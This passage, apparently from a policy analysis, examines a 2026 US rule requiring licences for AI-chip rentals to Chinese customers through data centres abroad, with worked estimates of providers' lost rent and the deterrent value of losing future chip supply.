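The way the government prepared the rule has also raised doubts. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving NVIDIA's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Rules written quickly are not necessarily bad, but they can easily leave details unclear, such as the treatment of several small customers.

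### Foreign providers and lost business

Local companies in the five countries now need a licence for chips that their American competitors can import without one. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier system that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and suggests that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) expected damage to the region's reputation and AI plans, but the article also presents the rule as a chance to strengthen local oversight.

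The exemption has a practical justification, since US officials can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But it covers only the separate requirement for the five countries. American companies still need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers from data centres abroad.

A provider loses less by refusing Chinese customers when chips are scarce, because it can rent the chips to someone else. Suppose a Chinese company pays $2 an hour for each of 1,000 H100s. If another customer would pay $1.80, the provider loses about $1.75 million a year by switching. If nobody else wants the chips, it loses $17.5 million a year, less the electricity it saves.

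The same figures can be used to estimate when the threat of losing future supplies would deter the provider. Suppose access to new chips is worth $50 million to the provider, and it would lose this access if the bureau caught it serving the Chinese company for a year without a licence. If another customer is available at $1.80, the provider would do better to refuse the Chinese company if the chance of being caught is above 3.5%. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, that chance has to be above 35%, before counting the electricity saved by not running them.

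Chinese customers may also move to Chinese-made chips, which the US rule does not cover. American suppliers would then lose the business permanently, and US officials would lose whatever influence they had over those customers. Supporters can answer that Chinese companies would not have rented American chips abroad if domestic ones were as good and as plentiful, so the rule should still slow them down.

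### What the providers' own interests achieved

Before the rule, self-interest encouraged providers to seek out the companies that Washington wanted to exclude. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large businesses that can pay for thousands of chips over several years, as the owner of a new data centre needs its customers to do. Lasting relationships give a cloud customer something to lose, but they also made these companies more valuable to providers.

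Identity checks would have made little difference in such cases, because the providers almost certainly knew who their largest customers were. These checks matter more now that some of those customers have a reason to conceal their identities by renting through other companies.

Chinese developers add to the demand that supports the value of every owner's chips, so the asset-value deterrent works in reverse here and gives owners as a group a financial reason to oppose the rule. If the rule lowered rents by ten cents an hour, a provider with 1,000 chips would lose about $876,000 a year even if it had never served a Chinese customer. Chipmakers also have a financial reason to oppose it, since data centres with more customers buy more chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between NVIDIA and Megaspeed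 alone.

Renting to these companies was widely understood to be legal, and many of the customers' projects were probably ordinary commercial ones, so the providers' willingness to sell does not show that they would knowingly help a criminal. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", and providers may yet have to defend some of those deals. But renting to a Chinese developer while the law allows it is different from what MaxiDed did, which was to sell servers to people it knew were committing crimes.

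A provider might not agree that a Chinese customer is dangerous, since governments themselves disagree about that. But now that the rule requires a licence, the provider has its own reason to refuse the customer, because it could lose access to the chips its business depends on.
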